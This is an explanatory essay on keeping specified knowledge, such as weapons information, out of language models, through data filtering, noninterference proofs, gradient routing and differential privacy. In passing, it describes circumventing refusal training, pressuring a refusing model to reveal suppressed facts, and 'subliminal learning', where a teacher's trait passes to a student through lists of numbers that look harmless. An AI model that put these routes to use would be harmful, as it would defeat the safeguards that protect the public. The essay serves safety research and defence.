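# Can a training pipeline provably keep specified knowledge out of a model?

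## What it means for a model to lack a piece of knowledge

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It gets its knowledge from training, in which developers choose a large body of text, the corpus, and run a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers, the weights, until the program predicts that text well. Sometimes developers want a model that lacks a particular piece of knowledge, most often knowledge that could help someone cause serious harm. The obvious way to get one is to leave the relevant text out of the corpus, and computer scientists have mathematical tools that can prove it was left out. How useful that proof is depends on what "lack" means, and people use the word in at least four different senses.

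### From corpus to product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a model into stages. Developers first collect text from across the internet and curate it, deleting duplicates and running filters that discard documents that look harmful. In pre-training, they fit the model's weights to this text over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a better assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they score its outputs and adjust the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. They then build a product around the model, with a chat window, perhaps web search, and filters on its inputs and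 outputs. Finally, they release the model, either through an interface they control or as weights that anyone can download.

Knowledge can enter at nearly all of these stages, and a filter on the pre-training corpus covers only one. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model from late 2026 whose pipeline has several places where knowledge can enter. Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexual material and sensitive personal data before pre-training, but filters aimed at individual harms are still future work. After pre-training, the developers trained a separate safety model from the same checkpoint, on its own data. They then combined its abilities with those of a second, more capable "teacher" by distillation, which means training one model to imitate others. A fact that the filter kept out of pre-training could still enter through the fine-tuning examples, or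 through a teacher that learned it from other data. Once the model is in use, the fact can also enter through a user's prompt or search results.

### Why developers leave things out

Privacy law and copyright give developers some reasons to remove text, but the more pressing worry is weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

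Developers usually safeguard a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by screening its inputs and outputs. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, concedes that these layers "don't change the knowledge stored in the underlying model", so a determined attacker may still get past them. EleutherAI, an open research group, argues in its post *Deep Ignorance* that a model with no knowledge of bomb-making is of little help to a bomb-maker even if it never refuses. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) applied this idea at Anthropic by removing weapons information from the corpus and training models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to random guessing. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that leading developers increasingly filter their pre-training data.

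The argument is stronger for models with public weights. A company that runs a model on its own computers can later add a filter or cut off a user, but it can do neither once it has published the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that nobody can recall the copies, and that anyone who has one can train away the model's refusals and run it unmonitored. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* rejects indiscriminate release for such reasons, though the company thinks there is a safe way to publish weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the study announced in EleutherAI's post, tested filtering training data as a protection for models released with public weights.

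### An archive under one of 1,000 towns

Suppose a fictional archive is buried under one of 1,000 towns. In the training corpus, 200 documents name the town, and thousands more give only the archive's distance from some well-known city. One distance places the archive on a circle around that city. A second distance, from another city, narrows the location to at most two points, and a third usually determines which is correct.

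The developer wants a model that lacks one target fact, the identity of the town. The excluded documents are the 200 that name the town, and the retained corpus is everything else, including the distances.

No filter is likely to catch all 200. If it lets 10 through, its miss rate is 10/200, or 5%. The developer can lower the miss rate by setting the filter to discard documents on weaker suspicion, but it will then discard more harmless text too. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that this trade can make even a poor filter effective, given enough pre-training compute. Accurate labels remain the limiting factor, and *Beyond Data Filtering* calls getting them at scale the critical challenge for the whole approach. For a single fact, a low miss rate can also mislead. Ten documents that name the town outright may be enough to teach it.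 The miss rate also doesn't count the distance documents, because they are not among the 200, so a filter with a miss rate of zero still lets all of them through.

The reference model is the model that the same pipeline would have produced from the retained corpus alone, without the 200 documents. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want researchers to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods whose result is indistinguishable, at least approximately, from this reference. Documents reach the model in random order, and Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that two models trained on the same data can give significantly different outputs. The reference is therefore a range of possible models. If the pipeline ran 100 times without the 200 documents, perhaps 30 of the resulting models would name the town correctly because of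 the distances, so a correct answer doesn't prove that an excluded document got into the training data.

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one random quantity tells about another. To use it here, imagine that someone draws the town at random, writes all the documents to match, and runs the whole pipeline. Call the town T and the finished weights W. Then

I(T; W) = H(T) − H(T | W),

where H(T) is an observer's uncertainty about the town at the start and H(T | W) is the average uncertainty left after studying the weights. With 1,000 equally likely towns, H(T) is log₂ 1,000, about 9.97 bits. If the weights always narrow the choice to ten equally likely towns, log₂ 10 or 3.32 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is about 6.64 bits. If the weights settle the question, it is the full 9.97. Zero means that the weights are useless for guessing the town.

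Mutual information is a demanding measure because it counts everything an observer with unlimited computing power could extract from the model, even if the model never states it. It is also an average, so it can hide a rare but complete leak. A pipeline that fully reveals the town in one run out of 1,000, and reveals nothing in the others, has a mutual information of only about 0.01 bits.

### Four properties that share a name

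A developer who announces that a model "does not know" the town might mean any of the following.

- *No influence*: the 200 excluded documents made no difference to the model. The developer would have got the same model, or the same spread of models, without them.
- *Silence*: the model does not name the town when someone asks.
- *No information*: the mutual information between the town and the weights is zero, so nobody can use the weights to beat a blind guess.
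- *Costly relearning*: anyone who wants to teach the model the town needs a lot of data or many training steps. The amount needed is the relearning cost.

Silence is the easiest to produce and implies the least. A model trained on the entire corpus, including all 200 documents, can be fine-tuned to reply "I don't know" to questions about the archive. It would pass a test that only asks it questions, but the documents still shaped its weights, and it still contains information about the town. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, 2026) found this pattern in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes. Jang studied 12 methods for making a classifier forget a class, located the internal features that belonged to the forgotten class, and used them to steer the classifier's internal activity while it ran. Under most of the methods, the classifier recognized the class again at a high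 rate. The information had survived inside the network, and tests of the output alone could not have revealed it.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reduces the problem to a model that reports which attributes are present in an input. When the model is trained to stop reporting attribute B while still reporting attribute A, its B output becomes small. This could mean that the knowledge of B was removed or only suppressed. Raising the B output again does not show which happened, because a real recovery must separate inputs that contain B from inputs that do not. In the archive case, likewise, if an attacker pressures the refusing model until it names a town, the answer is evidence of retained knowledge only if such answers are right more often than one time in 1,000.

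The no-influence property is much stronger, but a model that has it can still contain plenty of information. The reference model has it by definition, yet it trains on thousands of distances that together determine which town it is. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports an experiment with the same structure, in which researchers fine-tuned a model only on distances between a nameless "City 50337" and known cities. No training document identified the city, but the model could then identify it as Paris and answer questions about the local food. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models, so a reference model might well store the distances and never work out the town. It would then be unable to name the town, but an observer with a map and access to the stored distances could still find the archive.

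Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed, in-copyright images of Mickey Mouse, but the model can still draw him because the data included personal photographs of him that people had taken at places like Disney World and licensed freely.

The implication also fails in the other direction. Suppose the developer deletes all the distances and keeps the 200 documents, but blacks out the town's name and every other clue to it. The documents now influence the model, which learns from them that the archive exists and what is in it, but the weights contain no information about the town.

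None of the other properties implies that relearning is hard. Even a model with no information about the town can learn it from a single sentence repeated over a few training steps, because the missing knowledge is only ten bits and the model can already process language. Supplying the fact in a prompt takes even less effort and leaves the weights unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information well when the prompt included a passage containing it.

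The table shows the results for four versions of the archive model, assuming that no other text in the corpus is relevant to the town.

| How the developer made the model | No influence | Silence | No information | Costly relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything, then trained to refuse | No | Yes, until someone gets round the refusal | No | No |
| Removed the 200 documents, kept the distances | Yes | Not assured | No | No |
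| Removed the 200 documents and the distances | Yes | Yes, apart from lucky guesses | Yes | No |
| Blacked out the town in the 200 documents, removed the distances | No | Yes, apart from lucky guesses | Yes | No |

### A fact, a skill, a field

The last column is "No" in every row because the target is one short fact. The effort of relearning becomes a serious obstacle when the target is large. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field, while keeping neighbouring subjects such as biology. They filtered individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes, and trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam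 questions.

A single sentence can't restore a whole field of knowledge as it can restore the town. But the figure of 7,000 measures how far behind the model is, not how much training it would take to teach it medicine afterwards. Chance scores on an exam also don't establish that the weights hold no medical information. For a whole field, it is hard even to list the facts whose mutual information with the weights should be zero.

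Skills are harder to trace to particular documents. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model on another company's worked mathematical solutions without permission and must now undo it. The model can refuse every problem in that collection and still be better at mathematics because it was trained on them. A model can also learn a skill from small scraps of text. OpenAI trained its 2019 model GPT-2 on English documents that occasionally contained a few words of French, and Rathi and Radford recall that users could get basic French out of it. A filter that looked for French documents would have let nearly all of that text through.

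O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the corpus, and badly for general tendencies such as toxic language. They think this may explain why studies of filtering disagree, but they have not tested it directly. Even precise knowledge can have unclear boundaries. Someone who wants a model without the formulas of toxic molecules must decide what to do about high-school chemistry, because a reader can derive the formulas from it, as Bogen and colleagues observe.

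## Noninterference: a model that does not depend on the excluded documents

The strictest guarantee a developer can give about excluded documents comes from computer security. Suppose a general and a clerk share a computer, and the clerk must learn nothing about the general's work. Forbidding the clerk to open the general's files isn't enough, because the general's programs can still affect what the clerk sees. When those programs fill the disk, the clerk can't save anything, so a malicious program could fill and empty the disk in a pattern that spells out a secret.

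Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, replaced such rules with a condition on effects. They separated the model, which describes how the machine works, from the policy, which sets out what security requires of it (Purdue University, *Noninterference*, lecture slides). Under the policy, the general does not interfere with the clerk if, for every possible history of commands, deleting everything the general typed and running the machine again on the rest leaves the clerk's screen unchanged. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, reports that the theory has worked well as a formal basis for military systems that hold material at several levels of secrecy.

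For a language model, the excluded documents correspond to the general's commands, and the model's outputs to the clerk's screen.

### The definition for a trained model

Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, had in mind a company that trains a coding assistant on its own code, although each engineer may read only some of the code repositories. The assistant should use the code that an engineer may read and reveal nothing about the rest. Their definition needs five symbols:

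- D = {d₁, …, dₘ} is the training data, split into m security domains, such as one per repository.
- a is the user's access policy, the list of domains that the user may read.
- x is the user's query.
- M_D(a, x) is the response of a model trained on D. It is a probability distribution over all possible outputs.
- D =ₐ D′ means that two datasets agree on every domain in a. Elsewhere they may differ in any way.

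The model satisfies noninterference for the policy a if, for every query x and all datasets D and D′,

D =ₐ D′ ⟹ M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x).

The model's whole distribution over responses must stay the same when the excluded documents change, not just its most likely answer. If rewriting a forbidden repository raised the probability of one word from 1% to 1.1%, the model would fail the condition. The condition also covers when the model stops writing, so the length of an answer can't leak anything either.

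Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, attach permissions to single documents. They write ℓ(d) for the set of users who may read document d. For a group of users U, the set D_U = {d ∈ D : U ⊆ ℓ(d)} contains the documents that every member of the group may read. A system f takes a query, a dataset and a group, and it satisfies noninterference if, for every group U, query x, pair of datasets D and D′, and set of outputs S,

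D_U = D′_U ⟹ Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S].

The definition covers groups because people work together. If Alice and Bob write a report, the assistant may draw only on documents that both of them can read, and including a third author cannot add to that set. The definition uses probabilities because training involves chance, and it requires only that the forbidden documents leave those probabilities unchanged. Tiwari and colleagues' equation compares individual trained models, so it makes sense only if both training runs use the same random numbers. Wutschitz and colleagues add that their condition is the same as differential privacy with ε and δ both at zero, as long as users can read whatever they contributed.

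### The archive with all 200 documents left out

Call the 200 excluded documents E and the retained corpus R. Training also uses random numbers, which set the starting weights and the order of the documents, and ω can stand for all of these together with any randomness in the hardware. The developer's pipeline deletes E and trains on the rest, so the finished weights are

W = train(R, ω).

Now replace E with any other set of documents E′. They might name a different town, or contain only recipes. The pipeline deletes them too, so the new weights are W′ = train(R, ω). For the same ω the two files of weights are identical, bit for bit. It follows that, over all draws of ω and for every set S of possible weight files,

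Pr[W ∈ S] = Pr[W′ ∈ S].

This is the condition of Wutschitz and colleagues, with the weights as the output. The model's answer to a prompt depends only on the weights, the prompt and fresh random numbers, so the equality extends to every answer. If E′ is empty, W′ is by definition the reference model, so the developer has produced the reference model exactly. The guarantee still holds after the developer publishes the weights, because it covers the weights and not just the answers.

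The proof assumes that the pipeline deletes all of E and that nothing else in the pipeline, including the choice of R, depends on E. If the filter misses ten of the 200 documents, those ten are in R, and the proof covers only the other 190. The second assumption is easy to overlook, and several routine steps in building a model violate it.

The proof compares worlds in which E varies while R stays fixed, including worlds where the 200 documents name one town and the distances lead to another, so it does not concern the town itself. In terms of mutual information, I(E; W | R) = 0, so someone who already knows the retained corpus can learn nothing more about the excluded documents from the weights. But I(T; W) can still be anything up to the full 9.97 bits, because the distances are in R.

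### Exact designs that still use the documents

Leaving documents out prevents everyone from benefiting from them, including the historians who are entitled to know where the archive is. A developer could train a separate model for each access policy, but m domains allow 2ᵐ policies, so 50 domains would require about a quadrillion models. Training one model per domain is feasible, but a user who may read 20 domains would have to pick one of the 20 models for each query.

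Tiwari and colleagues found a way to combine them. They start from a model trained on public text and freeze its weights. For each domain, they add a small set of extra layers, called an adapter or "expert", and train it only on that domain's data. When a query arrives, a gate picks the most relevant experts, normally three, from those the user may use. The system then blends their predictions, giving more weight to the experts that have best predicted the user's text so far.

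Models with many experts usually learn their gate from all the training data. Even if such a gate picked only permitted experts, its choice could depend on the forbidden data and reveal something about it to a user. Tiwari and colleagues instead use BERT, an existing model that converts text into lists of numbers. Their gate converts part of the user's text this way and compares the result with a similar list for each permitted domain. It also favours experts with more training data, counting only permitted data. Forbidden documents enter none of these calculations, so changing them can't change the output.

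One faster variant of the gate doesn't quite meet this standard. It sorts all the domains, including forbidden ones, into clusters in advance and searches only the cluster closest to the query. Although it recomputes each cluster's centre from the permitted domains, rewriting a forbidden domain could still move a permitted one into a different cluster, and the gate might then pick different experts. Tiwari and colleagues present this variant as secure, but by their own definition it is secure only if the clusters don't depend on forbidden data.

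They tested the design with two older language models, GPT-2 on posts from 50 Reddit forums and OPT on 79 code repositories, treating each forum or repository as a domain. They measured accuracy by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For a user with access to every domain, perplexity was 38% lower than with the public model alone on the forums, and 44% to 62% lower on code, depending on the programming language. Fine-tuning an ordinary model on all the data, with no protection, lowered perplexity by 48% on the forums and about 75% on code. Access to a single forum lowered it by 11.5% on average. The design added at most 1.9% to the response time, although that figure assumes three experts running in parallel on three graphics processors. Merging the experts into one removes the need for the extra processors but reduces the improvement on the forums from 38% to 29%.

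They also measured how well the system predicted text from a domain that the user could not access. With many other domains available, the largest gain was only 8% lower for the forums and 4% lower for Python code. The forbidden domain had no influence on these predictions, but the system had learned most of what it needed from related domains. Withholding one domain would therefore not be enough to make a model ignorant of a subject.

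Wutschitz and colleagues favour keeping private documents in a database instead of training the model on them. When a query x arrives, software retrieves relevant documents that everyone in the group U may read and adds them to the prompt. The output is f(x, D, U) = g_θ(x, D_U), where θ stands for weights trained on public data, D is the full dataset, and D_U is the part of D that everyone in U may read. Because the output depends on D only through D_U, two datasets with the same D_U must give the same result. The same argument works for a model fine-tuned separately for each group. Wutschitz and colleagues compared both designs with a single model fine-tuned on all the documents under differential privacy.

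| Pipeline | Noninterference | Models needed | When permissions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone, with differential privacy | Only at a setting that amounts to ignoring the private data | One | Retrain |
| One fine-tuned model per group | Yes | One per group, and the number of possible groups grows exponentially | Retrain |
| Retrieval under access control | Yes | One | Applies from the next query |

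Wutschitz and colleagues gave GPT-3 the first tenth of a journal article's abstract and measured how well it predicted the rest. Its perplexity was 10.9 without any private documents, 9.71 when it could look up other articles by the same authors, and 11.2 when it could look up articles by a random author. Fine-tuning one model on the whole collection gave 10.6. This result makes the first row of the table look better than it should, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not offer differential privacy and they had to train without it. On a sample of 50 abstracts, the personal models reached 8.50 and retrieval from the same documents reached 8.42.

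Retrieval helps a lot with predicting an abstract. Tiwari and colleagues expect fine-tuning to work better than retrieval when a model must absorb a large body of material or a style of writing, because only so much fits into a prompt. For a single fact such as the town, retrieval is enough. The developer can keep the 200 documents in a database for approved historians and publish weights that never depended on them.

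Both designs need correct labels. If someone marks a secret document as public, the system will use it for everyone, and the proof will still hold, because the document was permitted under the definition. Wutschitz and colleagues leave this problem open. A company may know who can read each of its files, but a developer who sorts billions of web pages with an automatic filter has no such record.

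### Routing the documents into removable parts

Gradient routing gives up the exact guarantee in return for some tolerance of bad labels. After each batch of text, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of each weight's adjustment. With gradient routing, batches on a marked subject adjust only certain weights, which the developer deletes after training. Tiwari and colleagues sketch a relaxed form of noninterference in which the forbidden data may change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. The three routing methods below have no such bound, and the evidence for them consists of measurements on trained models.

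*Beyond Data Filtering* describes a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It reserves a small part of each layer for the subject to be removed, such as 64 of 2,048 hidden units and one of 32 attention heads (the components that relate words to each other). When a classifier is confident that a text is about the subject, the text runs through the whole network but training adjusts only the reserved weights. When the classifier is confident that a text is not about the subject, the text runs through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. All other texts train the network in the ordinary way. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

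Even perfect labels wouldn't make this exact. When the network trains on a text from the uncertain group, the reserved weights take part in the calculation and affect how the other weights change. A marked document can therefore change the reserved weights, which then influence the surviving weights. The developer could prevent this by confidently clearing every retained document, but a developer able to do that could filter out the marked documents instead.

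To measure the leakage, the researchers trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish text unmarked, so that it trained the network in the ordinary way. Then they worked out how much Spanish an ordinary model would have to see to predict Spanish as well as their model did after the deletion. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens went unmarked, and the model ended up about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000, so the leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. In their largest model on this task, with 64 million weights, the leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% as long as no more than 40% of the Spanish was unmarked. Smaller models leaked more. A filter's leakage is 100% by definition, because every document it misses trains the model normally.

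The likely reason is an effect called absorption. Once the marked Spanish texts have made the reserved weights good at Spanish, an unmarked Spanish text mostly adjusts those same weights. In the experiments, Spanish texts did change the reserved weights far more than English texts did. But the two languages changed the remaining weights by similar amounts, so the size of the adjustments can't be the whole explanation.

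A low leakage figure is also an average over a whole language, so it can't be used to tell whether a particular sentence, such as one that names the town, got through.

On a more realistic task, removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, the researchers compared SGTM with two filters. One removed articles labelled as biology, and a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. They expressed each result as a loss of training compute. The SGTM model was as good at biology as an ordinary model 1% of the way through training, compared with 5% for the first filter and 4% for the strict one. In the neighbouring sciences, the loss was equivalent to 38% of the training with SGTM, 7% with the first filter and 67% with the strict filter. In all other subjects, the loss with SGTM was about 5%, while the filtered models improved because they used the same compute on other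 text. When the researchers later retrained the models on biology, the SGTM and strictly filtered models took equally long to learn it, about 92 million tokens of biology text.

SGTM's advantage over filtering therefore depends on how accurate the labels are. In the Spanish experiments, SGTM removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did at nearly every error rate where the classifier missed some of the Spanish text. When the classifier missed none, filtering removed at least as much and usually harmed the model's English less.

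*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) presents a method for getting several versions of a model from a single training run. The method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive domain. Training on a virology paper, for example, runs the text through the network's shared core and the virology module. It always updates the module, and it updates the core with a probability that the developer chooses. Approved users get the model with the virology module, and everyone else gets it without.

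In the main experiments this probability was 50%, so the core learned directly from about half of the sensitive batches. Roland and colleagues chose this because it improves the core. They score a model by its compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary training run after which an ordinary model would predict the same text equally well. On a collection of children's stories sorted by topic, raising the probability from 0 to 1 improved the core's ratio from 0.90 to 0.97. It also raised the ratio on the removed topics, where a lower ratio is better, from 0.69 to 0.89.

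Even a probability of 0 wouldn't give noninterference, because GRAM also runs some ordinary texts through a randomly chosen module to train the core to work with modules attached. The module then affects how the core changes. The core would be independent of the sensitive texts only if the probability of this second kind of mixing were also 0. Without that mixing, though, the core worked worse when a module was attached, with a ratio of 0.87 instead of 0.98.

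In practice GRAM comes very close to filtering. On the stories, the ratio for removed topics was 0.77 with GRAM and 0.78 with filtering. Both are far from zero because a model learns most of what it needs to predict one kind of children's story from the others. Roland and colleagues then trained models of 50 million to 5 billion weights on web text, code and scientific papers, with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp as the sensitive domains. GRAM stayed close to filtering at nearly every size, and both methods removed more as the models grew. The researchers ran the two largest sizes only once each, and the largest GRAM model scored unexpectedly well on virology, the domain it was supposed to keep, which they attribute to the settings they used.

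When Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels, filtering did much worse than GRAM. The ratio on the removed domains was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM, though the ratio on the core was slightly lower with GRAM (0.96 against 0.99). They suspect that absorption explains this result too but have not tested that directly.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) addresses the case where a developer may not know in advance which document will have to be removed. In its models (NULLs), each layer has a shared "backbone" of 500 units and a pool of 8,000 "sink" units. Each source, such as a Wikipedia article, activates the backbone and its own set of 100 sinks, chosen by a random number generator seeded with the article's title. The developer removes an article by no longer activating its sinks. Nothing forces an article's facts into its sinks,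 but they tend to be learned there because the sinks are disturbed less than the backbone. Every article adjusts the backbone, which keeps disrupting anything that only one article teaches. Only about one article in 80 uses a given sink unit, so the sinks learn the fact first, and little pressure remains on the backbone to learn it.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on about six million articles and compared switching off an article's sinks with retraining from scratch without the article. On fill-in-the-blank questions, they measured how much more probable the right answer was than plausible wrong ones. Switching off the sinks removed facts that the retrained model also lacked, but kept those it could still learn from other articles. A little information leaked into the backbone, and more leaked as the sinks selected for different articles overlapped more. In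 a second test, they treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source. With that source's sinks off, the model relearned the books about as fast as a model that had never been trained on them.

This design would handle the archive badly if each document were its own source. Two hundred documents name the town, and the backbone is meant to keep what many sources have in common, so the name could remain even with all 200 selections switched off. The developer would have to declare the 200 documents a single source before training, and the removal would not cover any document missing from that list. Ghosal and colleagues did not test wrong labels, and they consider removal requests that don't match a predefined source an open problem.

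The choice between filtering and routing depends on how much the developer trusts the filter. Filtering gives an exact guarantee for every document it catches but no protection against those it misses. Routing gives partial protection against both groups of documents, but no proof. If the filter is poor, the routed model may well know less about the subject than the filtered one.

### How excluded documents get back in

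The proof for the archive assumed that E affects nothing outside itself. Real pipelines have many stages, and the proof extends to all of them if each stage reads only the retained corpus, random numbers, and the results of other stages that meet this same condition. If any stage violates the condition, the guarantee no longer holds, however little information passes.

The tokenizer is one such stage. Before training, developers build the model's vocabulary by counting which strings of letters are common in the corpus. If they count before they filter, the 200 documents can make the town's name frequent enough to get its own entry. The vocabulary comes with the model, so anyone can look for small towns whose names unexpectedly have entries. Building the vocabulary from the retained corpus alone avoids this.

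A filter can also reveal what it removes. Suppose the developer trains a classifier on the 200 documents, and it learns to flag the town's name. It then also discards travel guides and football results from that town. The finished model answers questions about this town much worse than questions about the other 999, so anyone who tests it on all 1,000 can guess where the archive is. This violates noninterference, because different excluded documents would have produced a different classifier and a different retained corpus. A fixed rule that discards any page with the town's name would satisfy the definition, since it checks each page separately and uses nothing from E, but it would leave the same telltale gap.

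Deduplication compares documents with each other, so it matters whether it runs before or after filtering. For example, two travel articles might be nearly identical, except that one has an extra sentence that reveals the archive. If deduplication runs first and keeps the longer article, the filter then removes it, leaving neither. Without the excluded article, the harmless one would have stayed. Filtering first solves this, but it doesn't help with near-copies that neither step recognizes, and Wutschitz and colleagues warn that deduplication is imperfect.

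Training settings can also carry information from the excluded documents, because a developer may choose the learning rate or the stopping point by checking scores on a test that includes that material. *Beyond Data Filtering* adjusted every finished model, including the filtered ones, with 50,257 extra numbers, one per vocabulary entry, fitted partly on the text to be removed. This was a sensible way to make the measurements fair, but a developer who shipped those numbers with a filtered model would lose the guarantee.

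Routing methods also have their own way of leaking information, through the training software. To save memory, training programs often add up the gradients of several small batches before they adjust the weights. Roland and colleagues explain that if those batches are meant to update different parts of the model, their gradients get mixed and nobody can separate them afterwards. They regard it as mostly harmless when gradients from sensitive texts reach the core in this way, but any such mixing violates noninterference.

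Synthetic data is probably the largest channel. Many developers train on the output of a teacher model, as Beam's did. If the teacher saw the 200 documents, everything it writes may depend on them, and deleting every sentence that names the town doesn't remove the dependence. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these numbers, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before, although the lists contained no words. The effect largely vanished when teacher and student started from different base models. They also proved that if the two start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

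The experiments tested preferences and other general traits, so they don't establish that lists of numbers could carry the name of a town. They do show that text can be unsafe even when a filter finds nothing wrong with it. To keep noninterference, a developer must also train the teacher, and any model that taught the teacher, without the excluded documents.

### Checking from outside

Outsiders need evidence about the training run to confirm noninterference. Questioning the finished model isn't enough, because the property concerns what the pipeline would have produced from other documents.

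*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to supply it. The developer records the training data in order, the code, and copies of the weights saved during the run. An inspector repeats some stretches of the run between saved copies and checks that the results match, allowing for small hardware differences. If the developer published a cryptographic fingerprint of the data beforehand, nobody can swap the data afterwards without being detected. The inspector can then search the data for the 200 documents. A few documents could still be missed if they were used in a stretch that the inspector doesn't repeat, or if their effect is small enough to pass as a hardware difference. The developer also has to show the inspector the data. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs,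 could in principle remove that need, but they require many times more computation, which has limited them to models far smaller than commercial ones.

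## Differential privacy: a limit on what each document contributes

If a filter misses ten of the 200 archive documents, noninterference does not cover those ten. Differential privacy does, because it limits how much any one record can change the trained model and needs no list of excluded documents. However, its limit is above zero, unlike noninterference's, and it weakens quickly when several records contain the same fact.

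### The definition

Survey researchers have used the basic idea since the 1960s. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people cheat on their taxes. Each respondent spins a wheel in private and, depending on where it lands, answers truthfully (55% of the time) or falsely (45% of the time). A "yes" is only 55/45, or about 1.22, times as likely from a cheat as from an honest taxpayer, so it is weak evidence about any one person. But with thousands of answers, the researcher can correct for the known rate of false ones and estimate the share of cheats. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) gives this method as one of the simplest examples of a differentially private procedure.

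For a language model, the random procedure is the training pipeline M, which turns a corpus D into a file of weights. Two corpora are neighbours if they differ in one record. The pipeline is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S can be any event, such as "the model names the town when someone asks for it". If δ is negligible, one record can make an event at most 1.1 times as likely when ε is 0.1, and at most 7.4 times as likely when ε is 2. As with noninterference, a guarantee for the weights extends to the model's answers.

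The term δ allows for rare failures, and Vadhan interprets it as an upper limit on the chance of a catastrophic one. Vadhan also explains why the definition needs the factor e^ε as well as δ. Suppose it only required that changing one of n records change no probability by more than δ. If δ is below 1/(2n), replacing all n records changes any probability by at most a half, so the output barely depends on the data and is useless. If δ is above 1/(2n), the definition permits a procedure that publishes one randomly chosen record half of the time. Using the factor with a very small δ avoids both problems.

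When both numbers are zero, the definition reduces to noninterference. D and D′ can trade places, so the two probabilities must be equal. A chain of neighbours connects any two corpora, so the probabilities stay equal however many records change. This is exactly noninterference if only the excluded documents count as records and the retained corpus stays fixed. If every document counts as a record, the model cannot depend on its corpus at all and has learned nothing. Differential privacy normally protects every document, including those the model is supposed to learn from, so a useful model needs an ε above zero.

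Experts disagree on how far above zero the privacy parameter ε can be. Vadhan suggests a small constant such as 0.1. Wutschitz and colleagues note that in theory only values up to 1 give meaningful protection, although values up to 10 have made actual attacks less effective.

### Clipping and noise

Most developers who train neural networks with differential privacy use DP-SGD, which *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the ordinary training procedure. Each step takes a random batch of examples, averages their gradients, and uses the average to adjust the weights slightly. DP-SGD changes each step as follows.

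1. Draw the batch so that every record has the same small chance of entering it, independently of the others.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), where ‖gᵢ‖ is its length. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Shorter gradients than C stay as they are.
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise Z to the sum. The noise in each coordinate follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC.
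5. Divide by the batch size B and move the weights.

In one line, with θ for the weights and η for the step size,

θ_new = θ − (η/B) · (Σᵢ clip(gᵢ) + Z).

Clipping is necessary because a gradient has no natural maximum length, so a single strange document could otherwise move the weights by any amount. Many developers clip gradients for other reasons, but they usually clip the batch's average gradient, which doesn't limit any one record's contribution. The random draw in the first step reduces the noise needed for the same ε, because an observer can't tell whether a given record was in a given batch.

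Each training step reveals a little about the records in its batch. A calculation called an accountant adds up these privacy losses and converts the total into ε and δ. Better accountants have given stronger guarantees without any change to the training. *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) reports that the 2016 accountant gave an ε below 10 for an algorithm that had a higher ε under earlier analysis, and that later work lowered the figure again.

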